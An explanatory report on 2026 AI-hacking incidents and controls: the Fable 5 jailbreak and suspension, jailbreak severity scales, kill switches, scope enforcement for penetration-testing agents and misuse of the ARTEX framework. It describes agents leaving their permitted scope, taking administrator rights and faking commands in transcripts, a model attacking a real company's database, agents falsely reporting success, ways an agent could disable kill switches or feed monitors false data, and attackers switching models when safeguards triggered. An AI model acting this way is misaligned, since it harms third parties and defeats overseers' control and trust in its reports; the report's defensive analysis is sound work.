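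Anthropic replied that Amazon had found nothing of the kind. In its own tests, many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic classed the work as routine defence that Fable 5 blocked only as a precaution.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have enabled, because they covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. According to CyberScoop, though, officials acted on what they expected to happen next, not on a more dangerous jailbreak that someone had already found.

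On June 15 about 100 security professionals published an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, head of the security company Sophos. They argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it, while adversaries kept building. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, named the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as one that would fill the gap.

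Several signatories run security companies, so they had a commercial interest in the models as well as relevant expertise. Their argument is most convincing for Mythos 5. Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, but the order also took Mythos away from partners that Anthropic had chosen because so many people depended on their software. The order isn't known to have stopped any attack, though it may have prevented some that nobody had started, which no one can count. Anthropic later found no malicious hacking with either model through August.

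It is also unclear whether the department had the power to issue the order. It has long issued private letters that restrict particular exports, often of chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one's breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that using software over the cloud is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the existing law does not cover it. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), questioned what the order meant for other American AI companies.

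Other agencies did not formally review the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the return of the models but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that it follows a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The government has since moved some of its scrutiny to before release, when a delay does not interrupt anyone's work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, for example, went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July. But the White House decided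 not to publish the framework for evaluating leading models that it announced in August, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). That makes it hard for a developer's customers to predict what might lead to another suspension.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

A government can't require a model to have no jailbreaks. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers and officials therefore need a way to decide which jailbreaks justify withdrawing a model and which can wait for a routine fix.

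Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on the sum of its scores on four criteria. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

Suppose an outside researcher, after four months of work, gets a hosted model to write exploits for flaws in database programs. No other available tool or model can write them. The technique takes dozens of attempts per exploit, and the researcher tells only the developer about it.

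| Criterion | What it measures | The invented case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Saves even experts days of work | High |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | Several flaws, all in database programs | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Dozens of attempts per exploit | Low |
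| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, reported in confidence | Zero |

The case has one high score, two low ones and a zero, so it falls well short of critical, the level for the highest totals. If the researcher posted the technique online, discoverability would rise from zero to the maximum, and the level might rise too, even though the model had not changed. If weaker models could write the same exploits, capability gain would be zero, so scoring would stop and the jailbreak would be level 0 whatever its other scores.

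The total sets a minimum level, which nobody may lower. Anthropic allows for raising the level if, for example, a jailbreak exposes an unknown critical flaw in widely used software or will take a long time to fix. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that one of the draft's examples of a critical jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many hacking tasks.

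If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's bypass would score zero for capability gain and be rated level 0. A government that accepted the scale would then have had little reason to suspend Fable 5. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it proposed the scale in the same announcement in which it defended itself over the bypass. The scale would do little to settle a future dispute unless an outside body did the scoring.

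Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* similarly favours having an independent organisation maintain the scale, such as OWASP, which publishes widely used guidance on software security. It also warns against repeating the history of CVSS, the 0-to-10 score for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its proposal. For years US agencies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores, which don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The government has since replaced that approach.

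The draft jailbreak scale has a similar gap, because it rates the technique without accounting for what the jailbroken model can access. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

By November, the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four. AI developers are still designing the scale that would rate their own models.

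A jailbreak's severity rating is useful only if somebody reports the jailbreak and the developer acts. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anyone can report a Fable 5 hacking jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

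### Six levels of stop control

A stop control is any way of halting an agent in use. Withdrawing the whole model is the broadest one. Narrower controls affect fewer honest users, but an attacker can get around them more easily.

| Level | Who can stop it | How fast | Who else it affects | Effect on an agent already inside a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Host, through its classifiers | Before the model answers | Honest users whose requests look dangerous | Slows it; it can try another step or continue with a weaker model |
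| Session | Host or operator | Seconds after the order, with the right system in place | Usually nobody outside that task | Halts it until the framework opens a new session |
| Account | Host | Quickly once identified, but that can take days or weeks | The real owner, if a thief is using the account | Halts it unless the attacker has another account or model |
| Customer | Host | As for an account | Everyone at the organisation, including its defenders | As for an account, but closes all the organisation's accounts at once |
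| Model version | Developer and host; government, by an order to them | Hours to withdraw, perhaps weeks to fix | Everyone who uses that version | Halts it until the framework switches to another model |
| Whole model | Developer and all hosts; government, by an order to them | Hours if hosted; impossible once the weights are public | All users, including vetted defenders | As for a model version |

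Blocking a request disrupts an agent the least, because Fable 5's fallback lets it continue with Opus 4.8. Ending the session has a more lasting effect only if the agent's memory is lost too. Many frameworks save the agent's plan and results on the operator's machine, so a new session can resume from there.

Closing an account works well against an attacker who has just one. The activist who rotated stolen keys could have lost any one of them and switched to the next. Closing the customer's whole account would cut off more keys, but a customer whose keys were stolen is a victim, and it might lose its AI tools just when it needs them to investigate the theft.

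The June suspension involved both of the broadest levels. On June 12 Anthropic withdrew the whole model, in both its public and vetted versions. On June 26 it restored one version to a list of named customers. This narrower measure was possible because the government had replaced a nationality test, which Anthropic could not apply, with a list of approved organisations, which it could. Vetted access therefore has a further advantage, because a host that knows more about its customers has to cut off fewer people in an emergency.

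### Noticing and acting

The speeds in the table are measured from when someone decides to act. OpenAI has built a system that stops a model's output in its research runs within 35 seconds of the order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically.

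This is an improvement on July, when OpenAI was still finding and shutting down versions of its research model more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. But most of that delay came before anyone gave the order, so if the monitor detects the breach, the automatic stop would help more than the 35-second shutdown. Both measures also apply to OpenAI's own research, where the company does not have to find one attacker among millions of customers.

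A developer can take months to notice an intrusion. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet, and found three intrusions. The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic didn't discover a fourth intrusion, from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious. An off switch couldn't have helped in January, because nobody knew about the intrusion. An attacker may need far less time than the seven months that discovery took, since some intrusions are complete within three hours.

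Stopping the model, like banning an account, leaves the rest of the attack in place. Suppose a thief's agent has entered the manufacturer's network and started a program that copies customer records to a rented server. If the host then closes the thief's account, the agent can no longer decide what to do next, but the copying program keeps running because it doesn't need the model. The thief can also continue by hand or connect the framework to a different model.

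To end the intrusion, the manufacturer has to disconnect the affected machines, change the passwords and remove whatever the agent installed. The host can help by quickly warning the manufacturer and listing what the agent did. Another company owns the rented server and can shut it down, but may not know what it is for. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosts, companies that offer AI applications and their users to each secure the systems they control. That fits an intrusion like this one because no single party can stop all of it.

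### Kill switches inside the agent

Some proposed kill switches are built into the agent. One is a secret command that only the agent's owner can send. Another is a monitor that deletes the agent if it detects signs of tampering or drift from its task. These designs would matter most for an agent that runs its own model on machines it has taken over, because no host can cut it off there.

Off switches built into models are immature and need much more research before anyone could rely on them in an emergency. The year's incidents include no example of one working. In July, the agents at AISI were shut down from outside, and those at OpenAI probably were too.

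Those incidents suggest how a built-in switch could fail. OpenAI's agents took administrator rights over an internal server and faked commands in their transcripts. An agent with similar rights over its own machine could disable a switch or feed false information to the monitor. Even without a wish to survive, it might treat the switch as an obstacle to finishing its task, as OpenAI's agents treated the limits of their test.

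A shutdown command also has to reach every copy of the model, including those on machines that have gone offline. The command itself is a weakness, because a criminal who stole it could switch off a hospital's defensive agent just before an attack.

A designer can avoid having to reach every copy by making the agent stop unless it receives fresh permission every few minutes. But a network fault could then halt a legitimate agent halfway through a repair.

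A hosted model already works in much the same way. The agent requests each new action from the host and stops if the host doesn't respond. The switch is also on the host's machines, which the agent normally can't reach. This is more reliable than a switch inside the agent, and in June it worked worldwide within a day. An operator who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need a host and can delete any switch that the framework's author built in.

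## How can an operator keep an agent within its permission?

A host can cut an agent off, but it rarely knows which machines a client has agreed to have tested. The operator, whether a company testing its own systems or a security firm hired to test them, does know and can therefore set much more exact limits.

The operator can write a limit into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. Alternatively, the operator can build the limit into the system around the model, so that a forbidden action fails even if the model attempts it. In the manufacturer's penetration test, for example, a firewall could drop all traffic to the factory floor.

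### How often agents leave their scope

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, measured how well instructions alone keep an agent within its scope. It used 30 website-hacking tasks in which the agent could reach its goal only by going outside that scope. In one, the agent had an ordinary account on a helpdesk site and had to check whether that account could read a restricted ticket. Its instructions prohibited changing the owner of any ticket, but it could read the restricted ticket only by reassigning it.

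Eight models each made 180 attempts under a stated scope. The share of attempts that broke the scope ranged from 13% to 66%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. Claude Opus 4.8 broke scope in 30% of its attempts, although it was the better hacker of the two when no limits applied. Rewriting the scope as a formal set of rules made no consistent difference.

These rates probably overstate how often agents break rules in ordinary work, where they can usually make progress without doing so. An AI judge also identified more than half of the violations, and a human expert rejected 14 of a sample of 50. Correcting for such errors gives a range of 4% to 62%. The test did not include the newest models.

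In a study closer to a real engagement, *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people in pairs by experience and gave each person eight hours to test the same practice network. One member of each pair could use Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model. Of the 20 people with AI help, 15 went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. Those with AI help made 505 out-of-scope attempts, though four of them made 87% of those attempts. Those without it made eight, and the same agent working alone made 73.

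The people with AI help also found almost three times as many weaknesses, so extra testing may explain some of the sixtyfold increase, but not all of it. The study covers only one model and one network, but it is good evidence that putting a person in charge of an agent does not by itself keep the agent in scope.

### Before the test starts

The operator begins with a written scope that software can check. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives the example of a client's letter that permits testing every subdomain of a website with up to 10,000 read-only requests in total. To enforce this, the operator has to turn the subdomain names into network addresses and count the requests. Written rules can also limit how fast the agent works. When the security company Praetorian tries common passwords across a client's accounts, it allows one attempt per account per hour, according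 to its *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*. A faster rate could lock the client's staff out of their accounts.

For the manufacturer, the scope would list the office network's addresses, exclude the factory floor's addresses, and give the test dates. It would also name the actions that need approval, such as changing a customer record.

Next, the operator has to confirm that the client can give permission for everything on the list. A common method is to ask the client to publish a random code in its domain's records, which only someone who controls the domain can do. But this doesn't prove that the client owns every server the domain's names point to. The bug bounty company Intigriti warns that systems under a client's domain or brand may belong to someone else. The operator should also compare the addresses with the client's current accounts at its hosting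 companies, and get separate permission for anything a supplier runs.

A matching name is weak proof that a system is one the agent has permission to attack. In one of Anthropic's misconfigured tests, according to Fortune (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and accessed a real company's database, which contained several hundred rows of live data. The company had the same name as the test's fictional target, and the model continued after it had apparent evidence that the system was real.

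### While the agent works

The network rules should block every address that is not on a permitted list. Aikido, which sells AI penetration tests, argues that scope enforcement "cannot rely on prompts or instructions" and has to cover every request. Aikido reports that in one of its tests, an application's behaviour led an agent towards the client's live systems, and the network rules blocked the request.

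These rules have to sit on a machine that the agent doesn't control. Otherwise, an agent with administrator rights could change them, as OpenAI's agents might have done on the server they took over in July. Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents* requires the operator to check the rules before the test by trying to reach a machine that is out of scope.

However, rules on the operator's side cover only traffic that leaves the agent's own machine. Once the agent can run commands on the manufacturer's database server, it can make that server connect to the factory floor, and the connection never passes through the operator's equipment. Only the manufacturer can block that route, so it needs a rule on its own network too. An address list also cannot prevent a forbidden action on a permitted server, such as reassigning the helpdesk ticket. To prevent such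 actions, the operator has to block those particular operations or give the agent an account without the right to perform them.

The client should create accounts for the test that have narrow rights and expire when it ends. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to replace test credentials after each round and check the logs for unauthorised use. Passwords that the agent finds along the way are harder to manage, because they belong to the client's staff and don't expire with the test. Markovic's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026) describes a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of credentials and login sessions between stages of an attack. The framework should record each password when the agent finds it, because the model may not be able to list them afterwards.

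An agent should get a person's approval before taking some steps. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wants human approval to be mandatory for ambiguous or high-risk actions, and for any action after the agent has broken into a system. For approval to be an effective check, the person has to see the exact command and target, and silence has to count as a refusal.

Approval can still become a habit. In the study by Yu and colleagues, only 7% of participants' replies to the agent restricted what it was doing, compared with 39% of the messages they sent when they stepped in unprompted. Many replies didn't need to restrict anything, but the gap suggests that an operator should have someone watching the work as well as answering the agent's questions. The operator should also keep approval requests rare enough for people to read them.

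The operator should protect the log from the agent, for example with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If anyone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the operator should regularly copy the latest one to a separate system. The log should also record commands and network traffic where they occur instead of copying the agent's transcript, because even a perfect copy would have preserved the faked commands that some of OpenAI's agents wrote in July.

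### Stopping and cleaning up

The stop button has to do more than end the model's session. The OWASP foundation's *Implementation Guide* recommends a two-phase kill switch. The first phase blocks new actions within five seconds but lets requests already under way finish. A forced stop follows within 60 seconds.

The same button should then revoke the test accounts, close open sessions and cut the agent's network access, because programs the agent started may still be running. The operator saves the log and other evidence before removing anything, because a careless cleanup could erase the record of what happened.

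To clean up after a test, the operator needs a list of what to remove. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), a study on a university's network, the agent's report template has a section for this, covering things such as a test account that the agent created. The framework should build the list during the test, and a person should check it against the log. If the agent has copied a staff member's password, the client has to change it, because deleting the operator's copy doesn't make the password secret again.

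### An old record that leads to the wrong company

Scope drift occurs when an agent moves from permitted targets to others, often through small steps that look reasonable. A common cause is following a redirect or a domain record to an outside machine, according to *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026).

Suppose the manufacturer rented a server for a trade fair website at fair.example.com. A domain record pointed that name to the server's network address. The manufacturer later cancelled the server but forgot to delete the record, and the hosting company gave the address to a dental clinic.

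Years later, the contract for the penetration test permits attacks on "all subdomains of example.com". The agent lists the subdomains, finds the old name, follows it to the clinic's server and gets in through a login page with a weak password. The manufacturer had no right to permit an attack on the clinic. But the old name was in the written scope, so an agent could make this mistake while obeying its instructions perfectly, and a proxy that checked only names would let the request through.

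The operator can prevent this by checking the address as well as the name. When the framework looks up fair.example.com, it should compare the result with the addresses the manufacturer has confirmed as its own, and block the connection if there is no match. It has to repeat the check for each new connection, because the DNS record can change during the test. The check causes some false alarms, since cloud services often move systems between addresses. Unclear cases should go to a person who can ask the client.

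*ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes similar drift in a tool that people actually use. In November, Joensen, of Baldur Security, aimed ARTEX at the company's own domain. The agent quickly began reasoning about companies that resembled the target but were out of scope. Joensen then added a domain record that led back to the machine running ARTEX, and ARTEX started building tools to scan itself.

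This was one tester's experience with one model, and Joensen planted the second record deliberately. He doesn't say how often drift occurred, but he considers it very likely when someone gives ARTEX or a similar tool a whole domain to test. He calls ARTEX extremely immature for tests with agreed rules.

### What agents enforce by default

Several commercial services build their limits into the software around the model. Escape's *AI Pentesting Scope* describes a proxy that blocks out-of-scope requests, with further checks inside the software and the scope repeated in the model's instructions. According to Praetorian's *AI Operational Guardrails*, the company's platform also sets its limits in code, and its AI can use only a fixed set of tools. CodeWall checks every action against the scope before running it, according to its *Guardrails*.

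Other suppliers leave more of the preparation to the customer. MindFort's *Scope and Guardrails* tells users to set the permitted targets and behaviour rules before they start an agent. Strobes' *Best Practices for AI Penetration Testing* advises customers to write their own lists of excluded addresses and accounts, and to set a spending limit at which the agent stops.

The small tool AEGIS combines both approaches. It has a fixed limit on its request rate, but it copies a bug bounty programme's free-text rules into the model's instructions, so a rule against automated scanning depends on the model following it.

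| Agent | What keeps it in scope | Other defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | Proxy, checks in the software, and instructions | 20 requests per second; the test ends after 10 hours |
| Aikido | Network rules | Excludes live systems; adding them requires a review |
| CodeWall | Check before each action | Avoids lasting damage; stop button; removes test artefacts |
| AWS Security Agent | Targets and exclusions that the customer specifies | Stores logs in the customer's account |
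| MindFort | Targets and exclusions that the customer configures | The customer also sets rate limits and rules for risky actions |
| AEGIS | Lists of permitted and excluded targets, and instructions | No backdoors or flooding attacks; asks again before an authorised exception |
| ARTEX, as Joensen found it | Drifted out of scope in his test | No human approval; no sandbox |

The figures for Escape's speed and duration come from its *Guardrails for AI App Pentesting*, and the details of CodeWall's cleanup and stop button come from its *Safety & Guardrails*. All the entries except ARTEX's are based on the suppliers' own descriptions, which don't include measurements of how often the agents act out of scope. A free tool can be better controlled than ARTEX. Joensen describes the open-source agent Strix as more mature and says it separates its parts properly.

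A shared standard could make it easier for buyers to compare these products. OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*, updated in April 2026, covers nearly all the controls described above. Its first tier requires a scope check before each action, a list of allowed actions enforced outside the model, human decisions before irreversible steps, tamper-evident logs and a kill switch. Only the second tier has rules for managing credentials, automated cleanup and keeping the log separate from the agent. A supplier could therefore meet the first tier even if its agent leaves stolen passwords and test accounts behind.

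The standard is also an early draft, and suppliers may assess themselves. According to OWASP's project overview, *APTS*, there is no certification body or mandatory outside audit. A cautious buyer can run a small test by setting up its own server, leaving it out of the scope, linking to it from a permitted page and watching whether the agent connects.

### Are familiar controls enough?

Many security experts think that established methods can manage hacking agents. Johnson (2026) interviewed several of them after the summer's incidents for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the break-ins seriously but objected to using them to support predictions of doom. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour,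 though these measures somewhat reduce capability and speed.

The controls in this section support that view. Security teams used address lists, expiring passwords and separate logs long before AI agents existed, and these controls work the same way however capable the model is. In Aikido's case, a simple network rule stopped an agent that was heading for live systems.

Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), of the US Army's cyber institute, are less confident. Their paper, *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, describes a "control deficit", a growing gap between what agents can do and people's ability to direct them responsibly. The paper is an expert analysis and doesn't measure the gap, but OpenAI's experience in July fits it. OpenAI had skilled staff, a restricted network and detailed logs, and its responders still let the tests resume after agents had taken over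 a server. Even established controls need people who understand what agents, a new kind of user, are doing.

Less skilled operators depend heavily on the defaults. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 60 respondents mainly gave an AI tool a goal and let it plan the rest. Of these, 43% said the tool straying past scope or safety limits was among their most frequent problems, a higher share than among people who kept more of the decisions. One respondent said the limits can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. A network rule doesn't have this weakness, but an inexperienced operator may not know how to write one. A commercial service can run the rule for them, while a free framework may leave them to build it themselves.

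An unskilled operator can also put itself at risk. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* warns that running one of these frameworks creates new ways to attack the person running it. ARTEX keeps its control panel, secrets and hacking tools in one place, so a hostile website that misleads the agent could expose everything the operator has stored there, including data from other clients.

Some operators know how to limit an agent but don't want to. A tester who hopes to find more flaws can add an address to the permitted list in seconds, and a company in a hurry can turn off approvals. A supplier can prevent some of this by running the network boundary itself and asking for proof before widening it. Lawful operators also have a reason to keep the controls on if they may have to pay for damage. Criminals have already adopted ARTEX. They have no agreed scope to enforce, and Joensen points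 out that the tool's lack of limits makes it great for them.

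## What happened when a free hacking agent reached attackers?

When Joensen tested ARTEX in November 2026, attackers had already been using it for about three months. The free framework came out in July. Its author withdrew it in October after reports of attacks, but other people already had copies, and researchers found far more installations after the withdrawal than before.

### How ARTEX works

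An account called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026).

The operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective in ordinary language. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. ARTEX keeps a shared record of what the workers find, so later tasks can build on earlier results. The operator can follow the work in a web console but has little to do once a task begins.

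ARTEX doesn't include a model, so the operator connects one, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi, and supplies the server ARTEX runs on. An attacker therefore usually depends on a code-sharing site, a model host and a company that rents out servers, each of which can refuse service.

The author intended ARTEX for authorised tests, but there was good reason to expect misuse. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that criminals were using HexStrike AI, an earlier free framework, to exploit flaws in Citrix software. The latest version of HexStrike AI was then about two weeks old, according to SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities*.

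### Inside ten operators' consoles

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published on November 5, reports 2,557 systems that hosted ARTEX or had hosted it in the past. Of these, 1,608 were live and open to the public internet. On ten systems, the operators had left the full database exposed, so the researchers could read the operators' instructions and see what the agents did and which models the operators had connected.

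Most of these operators set a goal and left the agents to pursue it. They came back mainly to ask about progress and occasionally to change priorities, as Gibson reported in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). In one cryptocurrency campaign, the operator set 292 objectives and gave no further prompts. The agents produced 230 findings and 400,791 messages, an average of nearly 1,400 messages per objective.

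The attacks were cheap, but their results varied widely. *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) gives the costs of two campaigns. From October 14 to 29, one operator attacked ten services that sell certificates for signing iPhone apps. The agents stole more than 300 certificates, but only three were usable. Model use cost an estimated $700 to $1,500, or at least $230 per usable certificate.

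Another operator spent $180 to $360 over five days attacking 13 sites involved in the trade of hacked game accounts. The agents found more than 190,000 logins for the game *Honor of Kings*. A sample suggested that about 6,000 still worked, which would put the cost at three to six cents per working login.

The cryptocurrency campaign earned nothing. Some agents reported a successful theft because a website had accepted their request, although no money had moved. In another attack, agents looking for a way into a wallet holding about $600,000 found keys to the cloud storage of a service that distributes iPhone apps. They overwrote files there, which could have let the operator replace apps that other people would install. The owners restored the original file, and the researchers recorded no theft.

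These agents were better at getting into systems than at judging whether they had achieved the operator's goal. This weakness offers little protection, because an operator who checked the results could correct many of the mistakes. The owners of the ten consoles are also a poor sample of attackers, because they had failed to secure their own servers.

More capable groups may direct their agents more closely. On October 29 the security company CrowdStrike described a China-linked group that used ARTEX, mainly with DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that a person directed the agents, which switched methods when blocked and avoided machines running security software.

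### Installations and victims

An installation is not an attack, because security firms and researchers also run ARTEX. Evidence of harm comes from investigations of particular intrusions.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on November 13, dates malicious use of ARTEX to at least August. It lists the targeted sectors as finance, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access, roughly an administrator's level of control, less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. The clearest harm in the notice is the theft of personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

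The ConnectWise case shows why the figures should be read with caution. ConnectWise sells software for managing computer systems, and its Cloud Backup product uses its own identities to sign in to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the abuse of these identities to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) reports that the group made 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute.

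According to the FBI's notice, the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, which are separate customer areas in Microsoft's cloud. But the text reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers to attempted sign-ins, as does EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026), which reports Microsoft's own assessment. So the figure is best read as a count of attempts.

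Microsoft found that most of Storm-0940's wider targeting failed. The group still gained lasting privileged access at many organisations, in several cases within three hours, as Greig reported in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026).

Security companies name hacking groups differently, so CrowdStrike's group and Storm-0940 may be the same one, and adding their targets together could count some organisations twice. Much other activity is unrelated to either. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), of the cloud security company Wiz, warn in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* that ARTEX attacks come from many unrelated operators. Wiz was tracking about a dozen campaigns. In one successful attack, the intruder used stolen logins to reach a victim's private code, moved into its cloud systems and gained administrator control of a group of machines.

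| Figure | What it counts | What it says about break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 2,557 (Check Point) | Systems that host or once hosted ARTEX | Nothing by itself; many may belong to lawful testers |
| More than 2,250 (Microsoft) | Tenants where Storm-0940 tried to sign in through ConnectWise's identities | Attempts, with no figure for successes |
| More than 200 (CrowdStrike) | Organisations that one group targeted in 11 days | Targets, whether or not the group got in |
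| More than a dozen (Wiz) | Organisations where Wiz saw activity from one campaign, with varying confidence | At least one serious break-in |
| About 67,000 (FBI) | People whose data attackers took from South Korean financial institutions | Confirmed theft |

The FBI's notice also came out during a run of outages at Microsoft 365, American banks and the US aviation authority. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence links ARTEX to any of them.

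### The author and GitHub

ARTEX's author had the most control over it before publishing. The author could have built in an enforced scope and a requirement for human approval, but Joensen found no approval step and saw the agent drift out of scope. An attacker could have deleted these limits, but the limits would still have helped careless lawful users and perhaps slowed attackers who couldn't edit the code.

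According to McCarthy and Ramati, ARTEX also left its console open to the internet by default, and the console often still had its original password. This exposure mainly hurt the operators, and it gave researchers much of what they know about the attacks.

On October 8, after reports of the attacks on South Korean banks, the author made the repository unavailable and said the project would become closed source. In a statement on GitHub, the author acknowledged that malicious actors had abused the tool but denied responsibility for their crimes. Removing the code stopped new downloads from the original page but did not affect existing copies or servers already running ARTEX.

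Selling a closed-source version could give the author back some control, because a seller can check buyers and withhold updates. The FBI lists a commercial version called ARTEX PRO, but The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) describes ARTEX-Pro as a renamed copy, so it is unclear whether the original author controls it.

GitHub could remove the original and the copies on its site. An English translation appeared there on the day of the withdrawal. By November 24 it had nearly 18,500 stars, which users give to projects they want to follow or recommend. The original had received 1,500 to 2,000 in ten weeks. Users had also made more than 6,900 copies of the translation. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, whose security researchers had published evidence of attacks with ARTEX a month earlier.

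There are reasons to leave such code online, since security firms can use it lawfully and defenders need to study it. The FBI found ARTEX on other code-sharing platforms, so removing it from GitHub would mainly have made it harder to find. That would still have been useful, because the FBI is partly concerned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks. Those people benefit most from a popular, translated copy on a familiar site.

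### The companies supplying models

Model hosts had more immediate control, since they could refuse an agent's next request. In the ten exposed databases, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Three of the ten installations had American models configured.

Check Point saw safeguards trigger only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. According to the FBI, attackers favoured the DeepSeek Flash models because they balanced ability with low cost and had no observable guardrails when an operator presented the work as penetration testing.

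A host selling these models could add its own classifiers. Because ARTEX's code is public, a host could also search its traffic for the framework's standard instructions, although honest testers would send the same ones. If every host refused an operator, the operator would have to supply the computing power to run an open-weight model. The iPhone certificate campaign alone used 36 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process, so refusals by all the main hosts would make large campaigns more expensive, even if they could not prevent them.

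Some attackers avoid the cost of AI models by stealing access to them. On November 13, Amazon reported that China-linked groups were using ARTEX to steal keys for AI models, then using the stolen keys to run the search for more.

Amazon saw this activity on decoy servers it runs to attract attackers, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. Activity on the decoys is good evidence of the attackers' methods but doesn't show how many real companies lost keys.

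### Server companies and target owners

A company that rents out servers can shut down a machine running ARTEX. Deciding which machines to shut down is harder than finding them, since several research groups found the open consoles from outside. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the more than 1,400 installations in one count ran alongside other malicious tools. Those tools are a reason to investigate, but authorised testers also use some of them to imitate criminals.

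The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and 1,458 remained up for 30 days or more. An attacker who needs three hours to gain control could break into many organisations in that time. The figures don't show how often a hosting company ended the activity, because a console also becomes unreachable when its operator moves it or puts it behind a firewall.

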